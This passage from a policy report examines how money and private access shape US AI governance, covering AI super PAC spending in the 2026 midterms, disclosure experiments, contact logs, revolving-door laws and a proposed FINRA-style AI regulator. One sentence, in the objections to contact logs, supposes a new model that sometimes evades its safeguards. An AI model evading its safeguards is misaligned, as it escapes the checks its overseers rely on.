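Philanthropists can also pay for people who work in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or two. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding Horizon's AI fellows while some of them worked in offices drafting AI rules. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic.

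Critics told Politico that Horizon's fellows were steering Congress towards the distant, catastrophic risks that worried their funder, and towards licensing rules that could protect the leading developers. Horizon says that it exists to supply technical knowledge that government badly lacks, and that its funders don't direct what fellows do. Politico later reported that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were also helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a long-established scientific society.

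Fellows don't need a donation to get a meeting, because they already work alongside the staff who write the bill. The placement is public and the office chooses whom to accept, so the arrangement is not informal influence by itself. It could become so if a funder with a stake in a decision privately told a fellow what to recommend. There is no public evidence that this has happened. A subtler worry is that fellows who hope for a later job in the same philanthropic network will shape their advice to please people there, much as a government tester who hopes for a job at a developer might.

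An office that takes advice on a bill from a fellow should tell the people affected by the bill who pays the fellow's salary, whether the funder is a safety philanthropist or Microsoft. Disclosure takes almost no effort and lets the office keep the fellow's expertise.

### Why donors face no conflict-of-interest rule

Section 208, the main conflict-of-interest law, covers only officials, so it does not apply to a donor who holds no office, however many AI shares the donor owns. An official who takes the donor's call normally has no conflict under it either, because money for a campaign or a super PAC does not count as the official's own investment. The ballroom money goes to a nonprofit trust, and section 208 exempts the president in any case.

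Bribery law applies only if someone trades money for an official act, and the Supreme Court has been unwilling to go further. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend without limit on elections, the Court reasoned that elected officials are not corrupt merely because donors have influence over them or access to them. That reasoning offers little reassurance, because Kalla and Broockman found that legislators' offices favoured donors even without a trade.

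The case for not restricting donors' contact with officials is reasonable. If a donation disqualified an official from dealing with the donor, a company could remove an unfriendly official from a decision by donating to the official's party, and presidents could not speak to most of the business leaders who supported them. Requiring officials to record their conversations with donors would avoid both problems.

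### Money that stays in the bank

Leading the Future had $31 million in reserve in July 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The threat of spending such a sum can affect Congress before anyone spends it. Kalla and Broockman repeat earlier researchers' analogy that a police force that counted only the robberies in which someone fired a gun would conclude that guns hardly matter to robbers.

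Suppose a committee has $30 million and an effective attack campaign against one legislator costs $3 million, so it can punish ten. If 40 legislators are considering voting for a bill the committee dislikes, each may fear being one of the ten. If all 40 vote for the bill, the committee can punish only a quarter of them. But if fear stops all 40 from voting for it, the committee spends nothing, and a researcher comparing its spending with their votes would find no sign that it had succeeded.

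Crypto companies developed this method, and AI companies copied it. Their super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and claimed credit when he lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that such committees get much of their leverage in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them.

A donor who raises a pending decision in a private call with a legislator does not need to mention money, because the legislator can look up the committee's balance in its filings. The public has no record of the call.

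Both sides can make this threat. Public First can make legislators nervous about blocking safety rules, or reassure those who support the rules that it will pay for their defence. When both sides have large reserves, their threats may partly cancel out, but legislators still have more reason to listen to the two sets of donors than to anyone else.

### Did the midterm spending deliver?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to White's tracker, as reported by Sataua. Both networks did poorly in the contests where they were most exposed.

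| Race | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | A Leading the Future affiliate and a committee that favours data centres: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint conceded |
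| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican | Ricketts won |

Bores's defeat may not have been a success for Leading the Future. He had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety, but Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports regulation, saw the lack of celebration from Leading the Future as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the result. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on the losing side.

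AI may not have been on most voters' minds in that primary. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a survey that ranked it 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. By November, the subject could hurt a candidate. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, as Stan reports.

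The share of the committees' candidates who won is a poor measure of their effect on elections, because a committee can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

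Backing safe candidates still makes sense for a donor who wants access, because the winner will be in office for years and may remember who helped. The donations that had the least effect on the election might therefore have gained the most access. Kalla and Broockman's experiment makes this plausible, but it will take time to see whom the new members of Congress agree to meet.

The general election also shows little about what would have happened without the money. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so many Republicans with AI backing would probably have lost anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that committees in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still finished with just over $20 million, which it can use to threaten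 legislators in 2028, but the threat is weaker now that they have seen candidates win despite such spending. Brown won a Senate seat even though the crypto industry, whose committee Fairshake had boasted of his earlier defeat, spent $64 million to stop him.

### The cancelled panel

Technology companies had given more than $600 million to Republican campaign groups, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Korean by 김 (2026) in *트럼프와 밀착했던 美 빅테크 '역풍'⋯공화당도 '거리두기'*. After the party's defeat, some Republicans blamed its closeness to these companies, and the companies began to hire people with Democratic connections. Digital Journal's *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said AI chief executives should testify under oath.

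On November 6, three days after the election, the administration cancelled a meeting of PCAST, the science council whose members include Zuckerberg and Huang. The council had planned to advise on Trump's new AI task force. The Energy Department's website briefly listed November 13 as a new date before the department withdrew it by email, according to 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report.

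The headline of *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) connects the cancellation with the election results. That is a reasonable guess, since the administration had just seen voters punish candidates for their links to the industry. But the White House gave no reason, and a sharp fall in technology shares the day before might also have made a public meeting with technology executives awkward.

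The midterms mainly tested how much influence the industry's money had in Congress. But the developer and the executive branch, which Trump still leads, mostly decide whether to delay or restrict a frontier model. The administration cancelled the meeting at which the executives would have had to give their advice on the record, though they could still telephone Trump.

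## What disclosure rules achieve

If the White House had to publish a list of Trump's telephone calls, outsiders would learn who had spoken to him, but not what the callers owned or whether he took their advice. Separate kinds of disclosure cover interests (what a person owns and who pays them), contacts (who spoke to whom about a decision) and reasons (why an official changed the decision). Publication achieves little unless someone reads the information and can act on it.

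| Disclosure of | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | An adviser's shares in a developer | An ethics official, who can make the adviser sell or stand aside, or the person hearing the advice, who can discount it |
| Contacts | A chief executive's call to a White House aide | People who disagree, who can answer the argument while the decision is still open |
| Reasons | An explanation of why a 90-day review became a 30-day one | A judge, legislator or critic who can test the explanation and press for a change |

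Disclosing interests would have helped little in May 2026, because Trump and the officials who had negotiated the order already knew that David Sacks was an investor. The officials did not know that Sacks was calling the president.

### When advisers admit a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing an adviser's interests can make the advice worse, although people who favour disclosure expect it to help listeners discount biased advice. The experiment, described in detail in Cain's dissertation of the same name, involved 147 students. Some had to estimate the value of coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Others acted as advisers, who examined the jars closely and suggested a value.

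Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, the estimator read about this conflict of interest in a note in large bold type. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error | Estimator's earnings per round |
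|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict departed from the advice by only about $2.50 more, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt the warning made it acceptable, or because they expected estimators to discount the advice and raised it to compensate.

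The coin jars were a flawed test because students tended to underestimate their value, so inflated advice sometimes pushed an estimator towards the right answer. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four local houses, which students could judge better. On average, advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when they had a hidden one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, later repeated the house experiment and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. Disclosure had little effect on the estimates in the replication, but when Sah combined the results with those of the original study, the people receiving advice were financially worse off with disclosure.

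Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether their pay would reward accurate estimates or high ones. When the choice would stay secret, 63 percent chose the pay that rewarded high estimates, compared with 33 percent when they would have to disclose it. The people they advised were also more accurate under disclosure, with 35 percent giving a correct estimate, compared with 14 percent without it.

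Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias in advisers who think their job is to put clients first, and increase it in those who think their job is to put self-interest first. Disclosure may also work better when advisers say that the law requires it. Taha and Petrocelli, in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people then discounted the advice more, partly because they were less likely to see the disclosure as a sign of honesty.

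In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) warn against relying on the more encouraging experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in lab experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Advice from an investor who sincerely believes that a safety review would help China is much harder to discount.

These results suggest that advisers should have to disclose their investments before taking a government post, while they can still sell the investments or decline the post. Disclosure will do less to restrain a developer's chief executive, who cannot give up an interest in the company and whose interest is already obvious.

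### What appointees' records revealed

Public disclosure can also help people who never hear the advice, such as reporters and members of Congress. In March 2026, the news organization ProPublica released nearly 3,200 disclosure records for more than 1,500 of Trump's appointees. *Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties Between Trump Officials* (Johnson, Roberts and Shaw, 2026) begins with Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, who ran the investment firm Cerberus until 2025. Feinberg oversees the office in charge of a planned missile shield, and Cerberus owns at least four of the companies that have won contracts for it.

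Feinberg reported selling his stake in Cerberus, but according to his ethics records, he could keep using the firm for tax, accounting and health care services indefinitely. This gives Congress a good reason to ask whether he steered any contract to Cerberus, though it does not show that he did.

The records also show how an official can formally remove a conflict of interest by giving assets to relatives. Todd Blanche owned at least $159,000 in crypto assets in 2025 when, as a senior Justice Department official, he shut down investigations into crypto companies. In an ethics filing signed in June, he said he had given his crypto investments to his grandchild and adult children, according to ProPublica. Section 208's conflict-of-interest rule does not cover adult children's assets. Experts told ProPublica that the gift was technically legal but went against the law's intent.

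Officials must name any client who paid them more than $5,000, but some appointees from Trump's first term appeared to have ignored the rule (The Intercept, 2017). In the 2026 records, at least a dozen officials declined to identify former clients, so their forms would not show whether any of those clients was an AI developer.

The information also came late. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Trump Team Financials*, ProPublica spent more than a year gathering the records and had to ask dozens of agencies, many of which were slow or never replied. NOTUS found that some White House filings reached the Office of Government Ethics more than six months after the White House seemed to have finished its own review. A form the White House had posted for Vince Haley, its domestic policy director, left out a former client owned by FBI Director Kash Patel.

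A government review of a frontier model may last only 30 days, so a financial stake that becomes public a year later cannot affect it. Even prompt disclosure needs someone to follow it up. IBTimes UK noted that Trump had fired 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, and concluded that what the records reveal had "largely gone unchecked".

### Lobbyists who never register

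Lobbying reports leave out anyone whose lobbying takes up less than 20 percent of their work time for a client. To find out how many people that is, the political scientists Tim LaPira and Herschel Thomas looked up the careers of a random sample of people from a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists. In *How much lobbying is there in Washington?* (2013), LaPira reports that 52.3 percent of the sample had disclosed no lobbying in 2012, with a margin of error of about five points.

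Being in the directory does not prove that someone broke the law, or even lobbied that year. People who call themselves "strategic policy consultants" can sell much the same service as lobbyists and stay within the rules. Of the former federal officials in the sample, 41 percent reported no lobbying. Those who had worked for executive agencies were less likely to report lobbying than those who had worked for Congress. LaPira suspects that people who try to change an agency's rule often do not consider this lobbying. If so, the reports are least complete for the executive branch, which reviews frontier models.

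d’Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, looked for unregistered lobbying in firms' revenue. They cite Tom Daschle, a former Senate Democratic leader who joined a law firm as a "policy advisor". The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, but Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016. Across the industry, a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when a former member of Congress or senior congressional aide joined without registering. Unregistered recruits who had never worked in Congress brought no similar increase.

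The gain was about as large as an average registered lobbyist would bring. If it came from lobbying, unregistered recruits who obeyed the law achieved it in less than 20 percent of their time, which is possible for a few stars but unlikely for most. Some may have broken the 20 percent rule. Others may have attracted clients through their fame or given general advice that does not count as lobbying.

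People who lobby without registering have little reason to fear getting caught. They measure their own lobbying time, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits lobbying reports for Congress, does not have to look for people who failed to register. Some rules also discourage registration. D'Este and colleagues note that restrictions in 2007 and 2009 made being a registered lobbyist more harmful to a person's career.

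### The log of meetings about federal rules

Making officials record contacts avoids the 20 percent problem, because the official must log a meeting however rarely the visitor lobbies. The best-studied American example is at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules. In the 1980s, critics complained that businesses were privately lobbying it to change them. President Clinton responded in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which works as follows:

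1. An agency sends OIRA an important draft rule for review.
2. Anyone may ask for a meeting about it. In guidance issued under President Biden, OIRA (2023) called this an "open door" policy and said its staff did not seek out visitors or give priority to particular people.
3. The visitors meet OIRA staff, usually with officials from the agency that wrote the rule. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* found that an average of 12 people attended.
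4. OIRA publishes the subject, date and participants online, with any documents the visitors handed over, according to the Federal Register.

The log does not record what anyone said, so visitors who bring no documents leave no public trace of what they asked for. After OIRA improved its search page, the Society of Environmental Journalists complained in *OIRA Actually Makes Searching for Secret Meetings Easier* (2014) that the meetings were "still secret."

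OIRA's record covers only contacts with OIRA during a review, so it omits a company that persuades the agency before the draft reaches OIRA. OIRA (2024) described itself as the only federal body that keeps a record of these meetings. Sacks's call in May would not have appeared either, because it concerned an executive order, not an agency rule.

White House visitor logs cover more subjects but list only people who enter the building, so they would have included none of the May telephone calls. Barack Obama published most of his logs, which allowed Brown and Huang to study executives' meetings. Donald Trump stopped publishing them in his first term.

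Even so, OIRA's log lets researchers compare contacts with decisions. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outsiders lobbied the office on 126 of them during the final review. Haeder and Yackee used software to compare each lobbied rule's text before and after this review, and found that about 18 percent changed on average.

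Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each meeting attended only by industry groups with 2.3 points. In one case, a drug industry lobbyist asked in a document for more time before a rule took effect for an asthma drug, and the final version allowed an extra year.

Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant link for meetings attended only by public interest groups. This is weak evidence that such groups have less influence, because the estimated change per meeting was larger, at about five points, but too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Industry did attend more often. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, reports in *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* that, by its own count, 65 percent of participants represented regulated industries and 12 percent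 represented public interest groups.

The study does not prove that lobbying caused the changes, as Haeder and Yackee acknowledge. Groups may lobby most on rules that are likely to change anyway. Cass Sunstein (2013), a former head of the office, writes that much of its daily work consists of settling concerns between government agencies. That work could change a rule whether or not a lobbyist visits. The study measured how much the text changed, not whether rules became weaker or stronger.

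### Why officials should also give reasons

A log can show that a change followed a company's request, but not whether the official made it because of the request. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency must consider public comments, and the draft it sends for final review already contains its responses to them. OIRA requests changes after this, so a lobbyist can win a late change that other people had no chance to discuss.

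A specific written explanation would give them something to answer. Trump gave public reasons for shelving the May order but didn't cite any of its clauses. A useful explanation would have included why 30 days was enough to test a model and why officials had earlier thought they might need 90.

Officials can give a respectable reason that is not their real one, or not realize what persuaded them. A contact log helps critics check whether an official's explanation repeats a caller's argument and whether the official also heard from anyone with a different view.

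### Three objections to contact logs

Logs may discourage candid advice, including warnings that governments badly need. An engineer at a developer might admit to officials in private that a new model sometimes evades its safeguards, but keep quiet if rivals and lawyers could read about it the next day.

The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020) reports that hundreds of groups held nearly 800 meetings with OIRA on 315 proposed rules over six and a half years, even though their names would appear in the log. Logging clearly did not keep lobbyists away, but nobody knows what they left unsaid. Officials could encourage candor by disclosing immediately that a conversation took place but withholding details of a security flaw until the developer has fixed it. A contact log would also leave out advice that officials give one another, since it covers only people outside the government.

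Another objection, which has some support, is that people will move their conversations to private phones. Cain's dissertation argues that disclosure rules can lead people to avoid whatever would require disclosure, even to their own disadvantage, and the number of unregistered lobbyists fits that pattern. A log is especially easy to avoid if it covers only one route. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Crypto Task Force Meetings* includes agendas and documents, but covers only meetings that people requested through an online form.

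Disclosure rules can cover informal conversations if they define a contact by its subject, so that a text message on a private phone counts as much as a meeting in an office. An official who hid the message would then be breaking a clear rule. The rules could also require companies to keep their own record of each contact, so that both sides would have to lie to hide one. These rules would not stop a president and an old friend from hiding a conversation if both wanted to.

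The last objection is that nobody will read the logs. Disclosure can fail even when experts read it. Lab Manager's *Study* describes an experiment in which telling scientific reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not change the reviewers' recommendations. ProPublica's thousands of forms were little use to most people until journalists made them searchable.

But a log can work with only a few determined readers. Pacific Standard's *The Secretive White House Office Lobbyists Use to Block Government Regulation* used OIRA's records to count nine meetings with industry representatives about a silica dust rule that the workplace safety agency expected to save 700 lives a year. The government would review only a few frontier models at a time, and each developer's rivals would have a strong incentive to read the entries.

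### What a contact log should contain

A third party can check a log only if its entries are precise enough to compare with other records. The minimum would be:

| Entry | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| The decision under discussion | Compare it with a public list of pending decisions |
| The date, time, length and form of the contact | Compare it with telephone records, calendars and visitor logs |
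| Everyone who took part, and who made the first approach | Compare it with the outside party's own record |
| Whom each outsider spoke for, and any financial stake in the decision | Compare it with lobbying reports, financial disclosures and company filings |
| What the outsider asked for, and the main facts offered in support | Let the outsider confirm or correct the summary |
| Any documents or messages | Read the attached copies |
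| When the official wrote the entry, and any later changes | Check the automatic time stamps |

Recording the time of day would settle disputes like the one over when Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in May. Recording the request matters because a subject such as "AI policy" does not show whether the caller wanted a shorter or longer review. Contacts from donors and campaigners who want a model delayed would need the same entries as contacts from companies that want it released.

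Officials should also list the meeting requests they refused. Otherwise researchers could see who had access but not who was denied it. Entries should appear within about two days, since the two weeks that the European Union allows would use up almost half of a 30-day review.

Finally, each official involved should sign a statement that the log is complete, even if it is empty. Without that statement, an outsider could not tell whether an official with an empty log took no calls or did not record them.

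## Recusal, waiting periods and independent decision-makers

Even if every contact is logged, an official could take a call from a friend who owns shares in a developer and do what the friend asks. Structural safeguards are meant to prevent this by changing what officials own, where they can work next, whom they may talk to during a decision, or who can fire them.

| Safeguard | How it should work | What it leaves alone |
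|---|---|---|
| Divestment and recusal | The official has nothing to gain from the decision, or takes no part in it | Friendships, ambitions and opinions |
| Cooling-off period | Contacts go stale before a former official can sell them, and an industry job becomes a weaker reason for leniency | Jobs outside the rule |
| Limits on ex parte contact | Nobody with a stake can argue in private while a decision is pending | Contact before the formal process starts |
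| Protection from dismissal or instruction | The decision-maker can refuse a request from above | Pressure from the industry itself |

### Divestment and recusal

Divestment removes an official's financial interest before a decision arises, while recusal removes the official from one decision at a time. Some state utility laws are strict about divestment. Under one statute in a collection from the Missouri Public Service Commission, commissioners who involuntarily acquire shares in a regulated company, for instance by inheriting them, must sell them within a reasonable time or lose the job. This avoids the kind of judgment the White House made in its waivers for David Sacks, about whether holdings are too small a part of an official's wealth to matter.

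Federal officials who sell assets to remove a conflict of interest can usually defer the capital gains tax. Special government employees cannot, although they are the officials most likely to have kept an outside business. They may also struggle to find a buyer for shares in a private start-up.

Recusal can deprive the government of expertise. If CAISI's only specialist in biological weapons owned shares in Anthropic, that person would have to stay out of reviews of Anthropic's models, and might have to stay out of reviews of rival models too, since delaying a rival could help Anthropic. A less expert colleague would take over. A model review may depend on one or two people, so a single recusal could matter a great deal. Recusal is also limited because section 208 exempts the president.

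### What waiting periods changed

Most studies of cooling-off periods measure whether fewer officials become lobbyists. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) came closer to measuring decisions by examining the electricity prices that state commissioners regulate. States restricted former officials' jobs at different times between 1960 and 1996, so the study could compare states that had just passed such a law with states that had not. The laws applied to public employees in general, so states are unlikely to have passed them because of electricity prices.

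In each of the first four years after a law, industrial customers paid 5 to 9 percent less than the baseline, which is the price more than five years before the law. The effect then disappeared. Prices for households and commercial customers did not change significantly. Even the temporary effect may be smaller than 5 to 9 percent, because industrial prices were already about 4 percent below the baseline in the year before the law, though this may be chance. Measured from that year, the further fall was at most about 5 percentage points.

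Law and Long suggest that the effect faded because utilities eventually had to recover rising costs and may have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as bigger campaign donations. Large industrial customers may have gained because the laws did not stop them from hiring former commissioners. A ban on testers joining AI developers could similarly help anyone it did not cover, such as investors or campaign groups.

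The laws also affected who did the job. Among 97 former commissioners, those barred from working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others, in a job that lasted six or seven years on average. They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to go into the private sector. The sample is small, but *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) had also found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise.

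*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off among state legislators. After a state restricted lobbying by former legislators, the share of departing legislators who registered as lobbyists within two years fell by more than half, but about 15 percent fewer new candidates entered politics. By March 2025, 39 states had such restrictions, according to a Cato Institute brief on the research.

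Unlike the commissioners, these legislators became more likely to try to stay in office. The rules may explain the difference, because commissioners who stay longer work on more cases and so face more bans later, while legislators face the same wait whenever they leave. A ban tied to particular models might therefore encourage government testers to leave early.

### How congressional staff avoided the ban

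In 2007, after a scandal involving the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, Congress tightened the one-year ban on lobbying by its former staff. The ban applies to people who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary, a threshold that has been $130,500 since 2009. Former Senate staff may not lobby anyone in the Senate, while former House staff are barred only from lobbying the offices they worked for.

The political scientists Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman compared staff above the threshold with staff who earned 60 to 75 percent of a member's salary. After the reform, the higher-paid group became less likely to start lobbying within a year. The effect was stronger in the Senate, and Drutman concluded that a ban covering the whole chamber works better. But the reform also made some other staff more valuable to lobbying firms, including well-paid Senate staff just below the threshold and House committee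 staff, who could still contact most of the House.

Some staff avoided the ban by keeping their pay down. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching examined the pay of 59,471 full-time staff between 2001 and 2016. After the reform, about 18 percent more people earned just under the threshold than just over it, a gap that did not exist before. One aide reportedly refused a pay rise to escape the ban. Staff who dropped below the threshold more than doubled their chance of going straight into lobbying, and they brought in more money in their first year than lobbyists still under the ban.

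This also makes Cain and Drutman's result harder to interpret. If people who planned to lobby moved into the lower-paid comparison group, the law would look more effective than it was. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that federal agency staff kept their pay below a similar threshold. A rule based on the work someone did would be harder to avoid than one based on pay.

### The rule for senior bank examiners

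Congress imposed a waiting period on senior bank examiners in 2004, after the lead government examiner at Riggs Bank had gone to work for the bank. A senior examiner who led the supervision of a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving. The ban covers work as a consultant or director as well as an employee. Regulators can fine a former examiner who breaks the rule or bar them from the industry for up to five years.

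Section 207 would let a former official advise a company behind the scenes, but the bank rule bars a former examiner from doing this for a year at a bank they examined. The restriction is narrow, because the examiner can join any other bank immediately. There is little direct evidence of whether the rule has made examiners stricter.

The rule would be harsher in AI, because a tester who had led reviews of models from all the leading developers could not work for any of them for a year. A longer ban might discourage good candidates from taking the job.

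### Private contact while a decision is pending

In *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, nearly banned private contact with agencies that were writing rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had been deciding which films and sports events pay-television channels could show. In the last five months of that process, after the public argument had ended, broadcasters met FCC commissioners or staff about 18 times, cable companies about nine times, film and sports interests five times each, and public interest groups not at all.

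The FCC gave the judges a list of contacts more than 60 pages long, but the judges could not tell from it what anyone had said. They called it intolerable that there might be one record for the public and another for those "in the know". They held that once an agency has formally proposed a rule, officials working on it should refuse to discuss it privately with anyone who has a stake in it. If such a conversation happens anyway, the agency must immediately put a written summary in a public file so that others can respond. Contacts before the formal proposal could generally stay private.

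The ruling soon lost much of its force. One of the judges, George MacKinnon, wanted to limit it to cases where private parties compete for a valuable privilege, because agencies write many rules for which a ban would make no sense. A different panel adopted his position later that year and criticized the original ruling, as FCC commissioner Quello pointed out. MacKinnon's version could still fit some frontier AI decisions, such as which of two rival developers may release a model first.

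The same court was more lenient in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about air pollution from coal-fired power plants. According to Cowen's *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the Environmental Protection Agency accepted almost 300 late submissions after the public comment period closed, and talked privately with interested parties, legislators and the president's staff. Environmentalists argued that coal interests had used these contacts to weaken the rule.

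The judges upheld the rule. They decided that the agency could hold such meetings if it put the important information in its public file and could defend the rule from that file. It did not have to record a meeting with President Carter, because a president needs to talk frankly with his own officials. The judges admitted that a president's private pressure could lead to a rule the agency would not otherwise have chosen, even if the file supported either one. Regulation's *Regulatory Oversight Wins in Court* (1981) welcomed the decision as support for White House review of agencies' rules.

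### Why these cases hardly reach the president

Neither case would have stopped the telephone calls in May 2026. Both concern agencies that make rules under procedures set by Congress. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so he can sign or abandon an executive order without public notice, comments or a record for a court to review. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of that act, including those the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models. CAISI's voluntary tests also fall outside the two cases because they are not rulemaking.

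A company may be able to get round limits on private contact with decision-makers by persuading a White House aide, who could then repeat its argument to them. The Justice Department's *Ex Parte Communications During FCC Rulemaking* concluded that White House officials could privately urge FCC commissioners to take a position. The FCC's rules required disclosure only if the contact was substantially significant and clearly intended to affect the decision.

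A president can limit such contacts voluntarily. In 1976, President Ford ordered White House staff not to discuss pending decisions about international air routes with anyone trying to influence the outcome. Those decisions resembled a frontier model review, since a few companies were competing for something valuable and the president had the final say. But the order didn't cover Ford's own conversations, and a president can revoke such an order at any time.

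### Regulators whom the president can dismiss

Congress used to protect some regulators from presidential pressure by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. That includes people who issue binding rules for companies or sue them.

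On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI commission would have no such tradition, so a president could probably dismiss its members for refusing to clear a model.

Congress could still require the Senate to confirm the members, or require decisions to pass by a majority large enough to need at least one vote from the minority party. But a divided commission might then do nothing. A deadlock would keep a model off the market if the developer needed the commission's approval, but would allow the release if the commission had to vote to stop it.

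### A FINRA for AI

A private regulator might avoid this problem because the president could not dismiss its board. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on July 14, 2026. He wanted it to have a board of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives", according to SiliconANGLE, and funding from the leading developers. Companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, at least 30 days before release according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), but up to 30 days before according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the tests had proved effective,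 the government could make them compulsory for any model sold in the United States.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the administration's version, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026). The body would report to the SEC and give Wall Street and AI companies a larger role in setting safety standards. The report's anonymous sources said that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled who would pay for the body or what tests it would run.

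The idea was popular with the companies it would regulate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful". Even Sacks, who had helped stop the May order, thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Their support may mean Hassabis had found a workable compromise, or that they expected to have a lot of influence over the new body.

The plan then lost momentum. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the administration had circulated a draft order to create the body. An order could not have done everything Hassabis wanted. Thomas (2026), who had proposed such a body in April, argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the president could sponsor a voluntary version, but that only Congress could make membership compulsory and the rules binding.

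### The constitutional objection

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise significant federal power to take office through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation, and nobody at FINRA takes office that way. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument in court.

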